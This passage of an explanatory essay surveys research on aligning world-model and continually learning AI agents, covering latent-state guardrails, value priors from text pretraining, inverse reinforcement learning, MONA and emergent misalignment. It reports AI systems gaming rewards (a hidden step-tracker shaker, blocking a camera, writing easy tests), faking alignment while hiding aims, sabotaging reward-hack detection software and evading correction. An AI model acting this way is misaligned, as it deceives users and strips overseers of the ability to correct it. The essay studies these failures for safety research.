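The immutable cost also stays fixed while the world model keeps learning, so the numbers this guardrail reads from the model's latent state can change meaning. Byrnes wrote that he didn't understand how this was supposed to work. A commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning enough for the guardrails, interpretability tools and human overseers to keep up. This might mean almost no change at its higher levels for five years, which would give up much of the adaptability that Silver and Sutton consider essential.

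Separate modules have an advantage for alignment. Byrnes points out that an engineer knows which part is the world model, which is the critic, and how training updates each one, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside them. A commenter replied that these labels may be misleading, because the actor and critic could each learn to predict and plan on their own. The actor might also fail to follow the critic's scores, in which case even a perfect guardrail would have limited control over what the agent did.

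### When the latent state contains the truth

A guardrail can work from a latent state only if that state contains the facts the guardrail needs. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study when this happens with LeJEPA, a training method for encoders. Its training loss combines a term that pulls together the representations of related observations, such as nearby video frames, with the bell-curve term that LeWorldModel also uses.

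They prove that LeJEPA can recover the true variables behind the observations in a simplified world. Each variable z is independent of the others, follows a bell curve and changes between observations as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old and new values. The best possible encoder then outputs the true variables exactly, except that it may rotate or reflect them as a group.

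The proof depends on how strongly different features stay correlated across the two observations. If ρ = 0.9, a feature proportional to z has a correlation of 0.9, the corresponding quadratic feature 0.81, and the cubic one 0.73. LeJEPA's training rewards high correlation, so any distortion of the true variables makes the result worse. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, only a Gaussian distribution gives this guarantee.

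#### A robot arm with two joints

To test the theory on images, Klindt and colleagues used a simulated robot arm whose position depends on two joint angles. One set of encoders learned from angles sampled from a bell curve, which covered the arm's positions broadly and evenly in all directions. The others learned from 10,000 episodes in Maes and colleagues' data, in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals.

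R² reached 0.95 with even sampling when nearby observations were highly correlated, but the overall R² never rose above 0.5 with the goal-directed data. The policy had kept the wrist near two positions, and the two joints moved at different speeds. In 13.6% of the data, the shoulder was also more than half a turn from its zero position. Because the data violated several of the theorem's assumptions at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each violation contributed to the lower R².

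The 0.5 figure measures how well the true joint angles predict the latent state, but a guardrail would have to recover the angles from the latent state. The encoders did better in that direction.

| Training pairs | Latent state from true angles (R²) | Shoulder from latent state (R²) | Wrist from latent state (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
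| Goal-directed, 16 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

At the best frame spacing, a guardrail could recover both joints fairly well. With consecutive frames, it could recover almost nothing about the wrist, and it could not detect this gap from the latent state. These results are for a linear readout from encoders that output only two numbers. A more flexible guardrail or a larger latent state might recover more.

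#### Directions and missing variables

Even if a model recovers the world's variables perfectly, the rotation of its learned space remains unknown. Klindt and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect planning if the cost function stays the same when that space is rotated. Distance to a goal has this property, so the theorem suits LeCun's task cost. A rule such as "keep hot air away from workers" concerns particular variables, so an engineer has to find the directions that represent them in the learned space before writing the guardrail.

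Suppose the latent state has two numbers, the first for temperature and the second for how close a worker is to the heater. On a normal night with a worker close by, the state might be (0, 2), and the guardrail penalises the 2. A developer then retrains the encoder from scratch. The new encoder is equally accurate but rotates the states by a quarter turn, so the same scene becomes (−2, 0). The unchanged guardrail still checks the second number, which is now 0, and lets the planner turn on the heater. The shifting states that puzzled Byrnes can therefore disable a guardrail even if the encoder loses no information.

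Other variables may not reach the latent state at all. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder fewer outputs than the world had variables, it preserved part of the variables' space and lost the rest. They couldn't say in general which part it would keep. When some variables changed much faster than others, the encoder replaced a fast variable with a distorted copy of a slow one.

A greenhouse could easily meet this condition. If temperature has a correlation of 0.95 between observations, its quadratic feature still has a correlation of 0.90, while the position of a worker who moves around might have a correlation of only 0.6. An encoder with two outputs would then do better by using both for temperature than by representing the worker, and no guardrail that reads the encoder's states could protect the worker. An encoder with more outputs might also keep the worker's position.

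The theory also covers only the encoder. A planner must predict what each action will do, and Klindt and colleagues don't prove that a system will learn to do this correctly. For training data, they recommend exploration that resembles an even random walk, because goal-directed behaviour visits too few kinds of state. A greenhouse agent trained on well-run nights would have few examples of workers close to a heater at full power, which is when the guardrail has to work.

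A curiosity drive could supply more varied experience, but Byrnes expects that drive, among others, to make the agent harder to control. Random exploration around real people would also be dangerous. Developers could avoid both problems by collecting the data in a simulator before release, if the simulated workers and heaters resemble the real ones closely enough.

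## What happens to human values without human text?

Developers who build a guardrail for a planning agent have to specify what counts as harm, because the agent has no built-in standard for it. Language models, by contrast, tend to continue a passage as a fairly decent person would even before alignment training, because such people wrote much of their training text. This tendency towards human norms and motives is a model's value prior. Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's cost module, traces this prior to an unusual feature of text pretraining and argues that an agent trained on video or on its own experience would lack it.

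### From observation to behaviour

A language model writes by drawing each token from the probabilities it learned in predicting human text, so its prediction of a person's next step is also its own next step. With π for the model's policy,

π(token | text) = p(next human token | text).

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

A world-model agent separates prediction from behaviour. Training on footage of people improves its world model but doesn't change the objective its designers wrote. The agent couldn't act on its predictions directly anyway, because they are pictures or latent states and a robot arm needs motor commands.

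Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed who stands in a queue for ice cream. Suppose people join the end in 90 of every 100 passages about someone arriving at a queue. A language model trained on those passages would write characters who join the end about 90% of the time. If a developer used the model to direct a robot, it would tend to send the robot to the end too, even though nobody had rewarded the model for queuing. The model would also learn to push in occasionally.

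A video predictor trained on video of thousands of real queues would learn that the line moves one place every two minutes, that people at the front get ice cream, and that others shout at anyone who pushes in. It might predict Ahmed's next move better than the language model could. Suppose its designers send the agent to fetch ice cream, with a penalty of 1 per minute. With six people ahead, the penalty is 12 for waiting and zero for pushing in, so the agent pushes in. The designers add a penalty of 20 for being shouted at, and the agent starts to queue. Then, when everyone in the line is looking at a phone, the chance of a shout falls to 30%. The expected penalty for pushing in is now 6, which is less than the 12 for waiting, so the agent pushes in again.

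In Byrnes's terms, the agent has learned a lot about what is and nothing about what ought to be. He argues, against a common expectation, that an agent which gains from following norms in 95% of situations won't necessarily follow them in the other 5%. Understanding people better wouldn't help, since an agent that knows what the others in the queue are thinking can better predict when they will look away.

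A pretrained language model copies without wanting anything, but Byrnes thinks people copy one another because they want to. For example, someone may try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take it up, but may be put off if an enemy does.

Byrnes estimated in 2025 that this copying accounted for about 99% of the competent behaviour of language models at the time. He illustrates the point with invented numbers for a difficult proof, where the chance of a correct answer is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies 95% of that improvement. Byrnes accepts that the share could fall a long way if developers scaled up reinforcement learning enough.

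### Evidence that text shapes disposition

If language models take their behaviour from text, changing the text should change the behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

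The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two options. In one, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching invented documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
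|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the aligned option. The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't. After all four models went through the same further training, the one trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary one. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model (9% compared with 34%).

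The study is limited because Tice and colleagues trained each model once, used no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and measured small models' choices in a quiz, which may differ from what a capable agent does over a long task. They also found that the good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when they later trained it on narrowly harmful data.

#### When the values arrive

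Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked nearly as well when added late. After further training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time if the examples were added only in the last 1% of the base model's training, compared with 13.2% if they were included throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a language model write short first-person reflections based on a written constitution, and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and made up about half a percent of the training text.

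Some models were trained on the reflections from the start and others only near the end. Minder and colleagues tested both on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The models trained on the reflections from the start chose the risky option less often and ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Those trained on them late ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models never trained on them. But late training was enough to make a model resist attempts to persuade it to abandon its rules.

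On these dilemmas, the advantage of an early start was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 in one with 3 billion. But the larger model was also trained on five times as much text, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The studies also used different kinds of documents and different tests, so it is still unclear how early values have to be introduced.

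#### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Anthropic, offers an explanation for such results. In its account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

This would explain emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a language model to slip security flaws into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens the kinds of character that would write such code, namely malicious ones. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly requested flawed code, because an obliging character would write it too. As further evidence, researchers found a feature inside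 versions of GPT-4o misaligned in this way that drove the bad behaviour. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Some characters in human writing are bad role models. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence by saying the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that any of Claude's later training rewarded it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* traces the blackmail that some models attempted in tests to similar sources. It predicts that more capable models will instead imitate their best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, which could be harder to detect.

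An agent trained only on sensor data would never have read about HAL 9000 or the methods developers use to catch a misbehaving model. It would also have no good characters to learn from. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no characters to draw on. They also think an AI might become less like a character if developers trained it on unfamiliar data, such as industrial sensor readings, or trained it to run machinery in hundreds of factories. The greenhouse agent is a small example of such a system.

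No experiment has compared a text-trained agent with a sensor-trained agent of similar ability. Tice and Minder varied their models' training text, but every model was still trained on a huge amount of human writing. Today's sensor-trained agents stack blocks and play Minecraft, and they can't understand a dilemma about a drug trial. A fair test would give a text-trained and a sensor-trained agent the same reward, ensure they are equally good at fetching ice cream, and count how often each jumps the queue when nothing penalises it. Until someone runs that test, the claim that the sensor-trained agent would behave worse depends on Byrnes's reasoning about how the two kinds of training work.

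### What could replace the text?

#### Copying people on video

The most direct substitute is to infer the actions of people in a video and train a policy to take them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this for Minecraft in 2022. They recorded about 2,000 hours of play with every key press and mouse movement, and trained a network to infer those inputs from the video. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

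This restores the link between observation and behaviour. A policy that copied people in queues would usually join the end, even without a reward for doing so. But Minecraft players all use the same keys, whereas people in a street move with muscles that a camera can't see and a robot doesn't have. It is also unclear what the policy should copy, because the same arm movement might be a stretch, a greeting or an attempt to stop a taxi.

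Video also rarely records why people act as they do. A novel may say that Ahmed felt ashamed after pushing into a queue, and a language model can apply that to waiting lists and shared kitchens. A policy trained on video has only examples of where people stand. Imitating people on video is still probably the best available substitute, and Dreamer 4 already begins with a policy that imitates recorded players. As with language models, later training on reward could weaken what the policy copied.

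#### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. If this succeeded, developers could give a planner the reward that people seem to pursue, without having to write it themselves. A common version assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β × R(action)),

where R is the person's reward and β measures how reliably the person acts on it. Suppose Ahmed joins the queue on 88% of his visits and pushes in on 12%. The formula then requires β times the difference in reward to be about 2. One solution is β = 1, with queuing worth 2 more than pushing in. Another is β = −1, with queuing worth 2 less. In the second solution Ahmed would rather push in, and reliably does the opposite of what he wants. Both fit every visit equally well.

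Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Any behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a way of planning. More observations can't separate these combinations, because they all predict the same actions. Choosing the simplest doesn't help either, because some absurd combinations, such as one in which Ahmed wants nothing and just happens to act as he does, are about as simple as any other.

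In practice, researchers assume that β is positive, meaning that people mostly do what serves their interests. This is sensible for queues but less so for a smoker who keeps trying to quit, because any conclusion about whether the smoker wants the cigarette or wants to stop depends on the assumption. A language model avoids this problem because it copies people's behaviour without separating what they want from their mistakes.

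#### Scoring human welfare

Developers could also train a score of human welfare on rated video, like the one Byrnes imagined for LeCun's agent. Byrnes argues that such a score would have errors that a planner can exploit, and that it would also have to determine much more of the agent's behaviour than a chatbot's reward model does. A chatbot already behaves in broadly human ways, and its reward model only shifts the balance between its existing habits, often with a penalty for moving too far. In an agent without a value prior, all of the behaviour has to come from the score.

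Byrnes also thinks such a score can't distinguish avoiding harm from avoiding detection. Raters mark down a clip only if they notice the robot pushing in. An agent trained on those ratings could learn to avoid either harm or detection, and Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid detection.

A language model used as the rater would bring in values it learned from text. Minder and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about adding values late, but they concern a single network rather than a planner that could exploit a separate rater's errors.

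#### Writing in social drives

In his own research, Byrnes is looking for a reward that would make an agent care about people the way most people do. He guesses that the part of the human brain's reward that underlies compassion and norm-following would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code.

He expects this code, which nobody has yet worked out, to have an unusual form. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI revised in January 2026, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's actions and the state of the world. Nearly every reward in reinforcement learning is of this kind, including winning at chess. A non-behaviorist reward depends partly on what the agent is thinking. In the queue, such a reward might make it unpleasant for the agent even to imagine the others' anger, which would discourage it from pushing in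 even when everyone was looking at a phone. This type of reward isn't automatically safe. Byrnes counts curiosity as an example and considers it a hazard.

A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) asked whether imitation could supply these drives without anyone having to understand them. People invent things without becoming ruthless, so a model trained on long records of human work might learn to do the same. Byrnes replied that language models can copy what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not how the person changes in between. The commenter's suggestion remains untested, but it would take much less work than decoding the brain.

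### Would a good predictor contain human values anyway?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would make the loss of text less serious. It holds that for most things in the world, the information that matters at a distance fits into a short summary. For example, you can predict how fast a hot-water bottle will warm a bed from the water's temperature, without knowing the position of every molecule. If he is right, very different learners should arrive at the same summaries.

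What people want might be one of these. It affects where they walk, what they buy and whom they avoid, so a model that predicts human behavior well may have to represent it, whether the model learned from text or video. Developers would then only have to find human welfare in the latent state and connect the cost function to it, rather than define it themselves.

Byrnes replies to such arguments that an agent can understand a goal without adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant people to eat their own children. People would understand what the aliens intended and would fight them. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a well-informed agent to become kind by itself, but Wentworth's hypothesis requires less, because the developers connect what the agent understands to its goals. Byrnes's harder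 objection is that someone still has to write code that makes the agent pursue the concept as people mean it, and an error there can be as damaging as an error in any other objective.

There is little evidence on whether a world model trained without human text would learn a concept of what people want. Most of the probes described earlier recovered physical quantities such as speed and position, and Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero showed that an encoder with limited capacity can drop a variable entirely. A world model might also learn several summaries of what people want. For example, Ahmed may buy ice cream every day, tell his doctor that he wants to stop, and feel glad years later that he stopped. Even if a model represented all of these accurately, the developers would still have to choose which one the agent should serve.

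### Children who can't read

Children are the clearest evidence that values can develop without text. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 that 18-month-olds often handed back an object that an adult had dropped, without being rewarded for it. In a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, three-year-olds objected when a puppet broke the rules of a game they had just learned. People also had norms throughout most of human history, when nobody could read.

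Byrnes replies that children don't get these norms from observation alone. They have evolved social instincts, so seeing other people wait in line also makes them want to fit in. He points to people with psychopathy, who can grow up around similar examples and understand what others feel but still not care. He also claims that attempts to teach them to care have only made them better at faking it, though clinicians dispute this.

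Researchers don't know how much of a child's kindness is innate, but even a child who learns all of it does so with a brain that finds some responses from other people pleasant and others painful. A world model trained on video has nothing equivalent. Training it on books too wouldn't necessarily make it kind, because people with psychopathy can read about kindness without becoming kind. According to Byrnes, a language model gets its norms from imitating text. A planner that used the same text only to improve its predictions would learn much more about norms such as queuing, but would still jump the queue when nobody was looking.

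## Can an agent that never stops learning stay aligned?

An agent that starts without human norms might still learn them from people's reactions, provided it kept learning for as long as it ran. The people in the ice-cream queue would complain, and their complaints would change what earns the agent a reward. Silver and Sutton (2025) propose something like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Their proposal relies on continual learning, which means the system keeps learning after release and so its behaviour keeps changing.

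### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, as an early sign of the shift from human data to experience. It started with about 100,000 proofs from mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

They use a health assistant as an example. It would have one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, in which it reads data from the user's wearable devices and learns how its earlier advice turned out. A chatbot usually carries little from one conversation to the next. The assistant could also give advice that does nothing for a week, or even sets the user back, if it helps the user by the end of the year.

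Agents of this kind would act as well as talk. Silver and Sutton describe them running code, using a computer through its ordinary interface, operating a telescope or controlling a robot arm in a laboratory.

Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened after an action. In most training on human feedback, a rater judges the AI's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it limits the agent, which can't learn a good strategy that the rater undervalues. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it proved key to winning. A grounded reward can still come from a person, such as someone who has eaten a cake and reports that it was good, but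 not from an expert who has only read the recipe.

The agents would also plan with a world model. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how the recommendation would affect the user's heart rate, sleep and next messages. It would keep correcting the model as results came in. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and accept that this may make the agents harder to interpret.

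### A reward that users can adjust

An agent that maximised a single signal, such as daily steps, would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward calculated from measured signals. At the upper level, the user's feedback changes which signals the calculation uses and how it combines them.

In a simple version, a health assistant's reward for one day might be

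R = w₁ × steps (in thousands) + w₂ × hours of sleep.

Suppose both weights start at 1. A day with 8,000 steps and seven hours of sleep scores 15, and a day with 14,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 19, so the assistant pushes the user to run more and sleep less. The user complains of being tired, and the upper level raises w₂, the weight on sleep, to 4. The first day now scores 36 and the second 34, so the assistant starts to protect the user's sleep. The main attraction of the design is that a few complaints can redirect a large amount of learning that needs no human input.

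Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for agents that learn from experience. First, the agent can adapt when its surroundings change, for example when hardware fails or a pandemic begins, and it could notice that its behaviour distresses people and stop. Second, people can correct a bad reward step by step, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Third, experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement. Silver and Sutton concede that long-running autonomous agents leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that correcting the reward doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

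The argument about physical time is the weakest of the three, because it doesn't cover agents that learn in simulation or do all their work on computers. The overall case depends mostly on the argument about correction, which is the one critics have attacked.

### Whether any of the rewards is safe

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but he denies that the two researchers know how to align them. He pictures the upper level of their proposal as a small learning system with "good" and "bad" buttons that sets the weights on perhaps 100 reward signals. He calls the resulting family of rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every possible setting of the weights rewards something dangerous, a clever way of choosing among the settings doesn't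 help.

One of his examples is an agent that attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the health assistant controls a household robot that could do this, and a sensor in the bed records sleep. With 40,000 false steps and seven hours of sleep, the assistant earns 68 for the day instead of 36. No positive value of w₁ fixes the problem, since more recorded steps always earn more. Setting w₁ to zero would fix it, but the assistant would then have no reason to encourage walking.

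In Byrnes's other cases, an agent rewarded for heart rate and steps could force its user to exercise, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent something else to manipulate. On a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, Silver suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would change course once making paperclips began to distress people, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could increase its reward by suppressing them.

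Byrnes admits that the snake pit argument depends partly on how he reads a vague proposal. Silver and Sutton suggest that the reward could be a neural network that takes in all of the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. Such a network could learn to give less reward for using a paint shaker, and nobody has proved that every such network is dangerous. But training on the user's feedback would have to produce a safe one, and users can object only to what they notice.

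In a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton write that one can also view the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, with the adjustable signals as a means of maximising it. On that view, the agent has the fixed objective of getting good feedback, so the usual problem of an imperfect fixed objective returns.

### Planning around correction

Engineers already correct agents by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. In the racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, an agent scored points by driving a burning boat in circles. An engineer could respond by adding rewards for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects this loop to keep working for a good while and produce impressive and profitable systems.

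He argues that it will stop working when an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. A person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, and an agent that expects its programmers to intervene could likewise prepare for that. The health assistant's reward over a month shows the incentive to do so. Suppose a user who sees the shaker takes the tracker back after one day, and the assistant scores every day using its current weights.

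| Plan | Reward on the first day | Reward over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 36 | 1,080 |
| Shaker in plain view | 68 | 1,112 |
| Hidden shaker | 68 | 2,040 |

Nobody rewarded the assistant for deception itself, but once it can predict what the user will do, hiding the shaker earns the most reward. The upper level won't help, because the user has nothing to complain about.

Correcting a fault after it appears can also be too late. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates bad rewards with King Midas, whose wish turns his food, his water and finally his daughter to gold. If the genie had accepted feedback, Midas could have withdrawn the wish after the first ruined meal, but withdrawing it after he touched his daughter would have been too late to save her.

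A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that reward hacking might limit what AI systems can do, so companies would have to solve it before building very capable ones. Byrnes answered that companies can train away flagrant lying and cheating with the ordinary loop, because those faults are easy to see. He was discussing o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that had been caught making things up. If he is right, commercial pressure will remove the visible faults and leave the ones an agent conceals.

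#### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Correcting an agent is also harder when it plans with a critic, a learned estimate of future reward. The agent uses the critic to evaluate a plan before acting, and the real reward corrects the critic only afterwards. Byrnes points out that this is too late for some plans, such as one in which the agent copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward. He compares the situation to that of a person who avoids an addictive drug because of their present values. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but the person never takes it, so the reward never changes those values.

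Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in 2022, with a platform game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made this mistake much less common.

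They found a similar error in a game where an agent opens chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

The agents in these tests had stopped learning. If the CoinRun agent had continued to learn, it would have missed out on reward whenever it ran past the coin, and it would probably have corrected the habit. Continual learning therefore helps with mistakes that an agent can survive and learn from, but not with irreversible mistakes or situations that the agent has learned to avoid.

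### Shorter horizons

A designer could try to prevent elaborate schemes by rewarding the agent only for immediate results. In the table above, the hidden shaker and the visible one earn the same reward on the first day, so an assistant that cared only about that day would still use the shaker but gain nothing from hiding it. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards might reduce the danger of an agent working to disempower people. But he objects that the designer would also lose long-range planning, one of the main attractions of the era of experience. An assistant with a one-day horizon would never recommend a rest day to improve the following month.

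In January 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published MONA, which tries to keep some of the benefit of planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains it on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

ordinary training: r(t) + r(t + 1) + r(t + 2) + …

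MONA: r(t) + approval(t).

The overseer can approve an action because it looks useful for the future, but the action's actual later results never affect whether training reinforces it. An agent can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer sees the point of each step. If the agent takes a strange step that makes cheating possible later, the reward from cheating doesn't reinforce that step.

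In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world earned a reward for every box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera and then push in more boxes, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one. In another experiment, a language model wrote the tests for a program and then the program itself, and earned a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA avoided this and wrote programs that did better by an independent measure.

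MONA has two limits. It doesn't stop a hack that takes a single step, such as using the shaker openly. It also prevents an agent from learning a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't recognise the strategy as good beforehand. An overseer who shared the commentators' opinion of AlphaGo's 37th move would have given it a low rating. MONA's approval is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove. One DeepMind group describes the ability to find strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while another describes it as a goal. A better overseer would reject fewer good strategies, but MONA's safety comes from not letting the agent go far beyond what the overseer can judge.

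Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton on this point. He thinks MONA is too limiting and that real general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, which worries him.

### What Sutton and Silver have said since

Sutton answered Byrnes on X by 25 April 2025, and Byrnes responded with his own thread. Sutton's talks suggest that the two disagree about more than the reward. A month later, at a conference in Edmonton, he described calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as fear-driven attempts at centralised control (Hemmadi, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, 2025). BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes the alternative he favours, "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. That September he told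 an audience in Shanghai that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy. If he is right, how to make an agent adopt its users' goals matters less than how agents with different goals can live together.

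Cooperation of this kind is stable as long as each side gains more from it than from taking what the other has. Byrnes offers the European arrival in the Americas as a counterexample. Europeans could have profited from trading with Native Americans, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking their land and goods. Sutton's position would be stronger if he explained what would keep a much more capable agent cooperative once it no longer needed people.

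Silver has moved further from human data. Kahn quotes Silver's aim for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, as "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who write as investors in the company, describe an agent that learns without pretraining or imitation "in a world built to teach it". By contrast, AlphaProof started from human proofs, and the 2025 paper allowed for language models within the planning process. Huang and Lin don't name a reward function or explain how people would correct the agent.

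An agent trained in an artificial world would also lose part of the protection Silver and Sutton claimed, because a simulation can run much faster than a real-world process such as a drug trial. But its early mistakes would harm nobody, and its designers could control what it encountered.

### When cheating spreads

The two-level reward assumes that people can correct faults one at a time. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study, suggests that one fault can lead to others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the program exit early with a success signal so that the tests never run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

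At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the software in 12% of attempts.

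Ordinary training on human feedback only partly corrected the model's misalignment. The model behaved well in conversations like those in the feedback training, but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. A user who judged it by its conversation would have thought the training had worked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that did help: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third, which they call inoculation prompting, the model cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Marks and colleagues' account of characters would explain this, since an obliging character would also cheat if told it was acceptable.

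That explanation makes it hard to predict what a planner without text pretraining would do. It might cheat on a test without becoming hostile in other ways, because it never learned that cheaters are often villains. It also couldn't understand the inoculation, which is a sentence. Such an agent would most likely resemble language models in paying attention to whatever produces its score. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents which misbehaved during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

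### After the safety test

Developers test today's models before release and can repeat the test on the same model later. In Sutton's view, as the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel summarises it, agents should learn on the job without a separate training phase. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, also considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces of real AI, according to The Decoder. An agent that keeps learning has no finished version to test, so test results from March would describe a system that has changed by April.

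The agent's errors can also reinforce themselves, because its actions determine what it learns from. Suppose the health assistant suggests a morning run when the user has a cold, and the user complains. If the assistant stops suggesting morning runs, it will never get evidence that the user normally enjoys them. A harmful habit can persist in the same way, especially if the people it harms stop using the system and no longer give feedback.

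Copies of the agent would also become different from one another. Suppose 10,000 assistants start out identical and update themselves every week on their own users' data. If each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious, lasting fault, about 500 of them (5%) will have one after a year. A tester who examined 20 of them would have a 36% chance of finding no fault. In practice the faults wouldn't be independent, since a new phone or a popular diet could affect thousands of assistants in the same week.

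#### Whether safety training lasts

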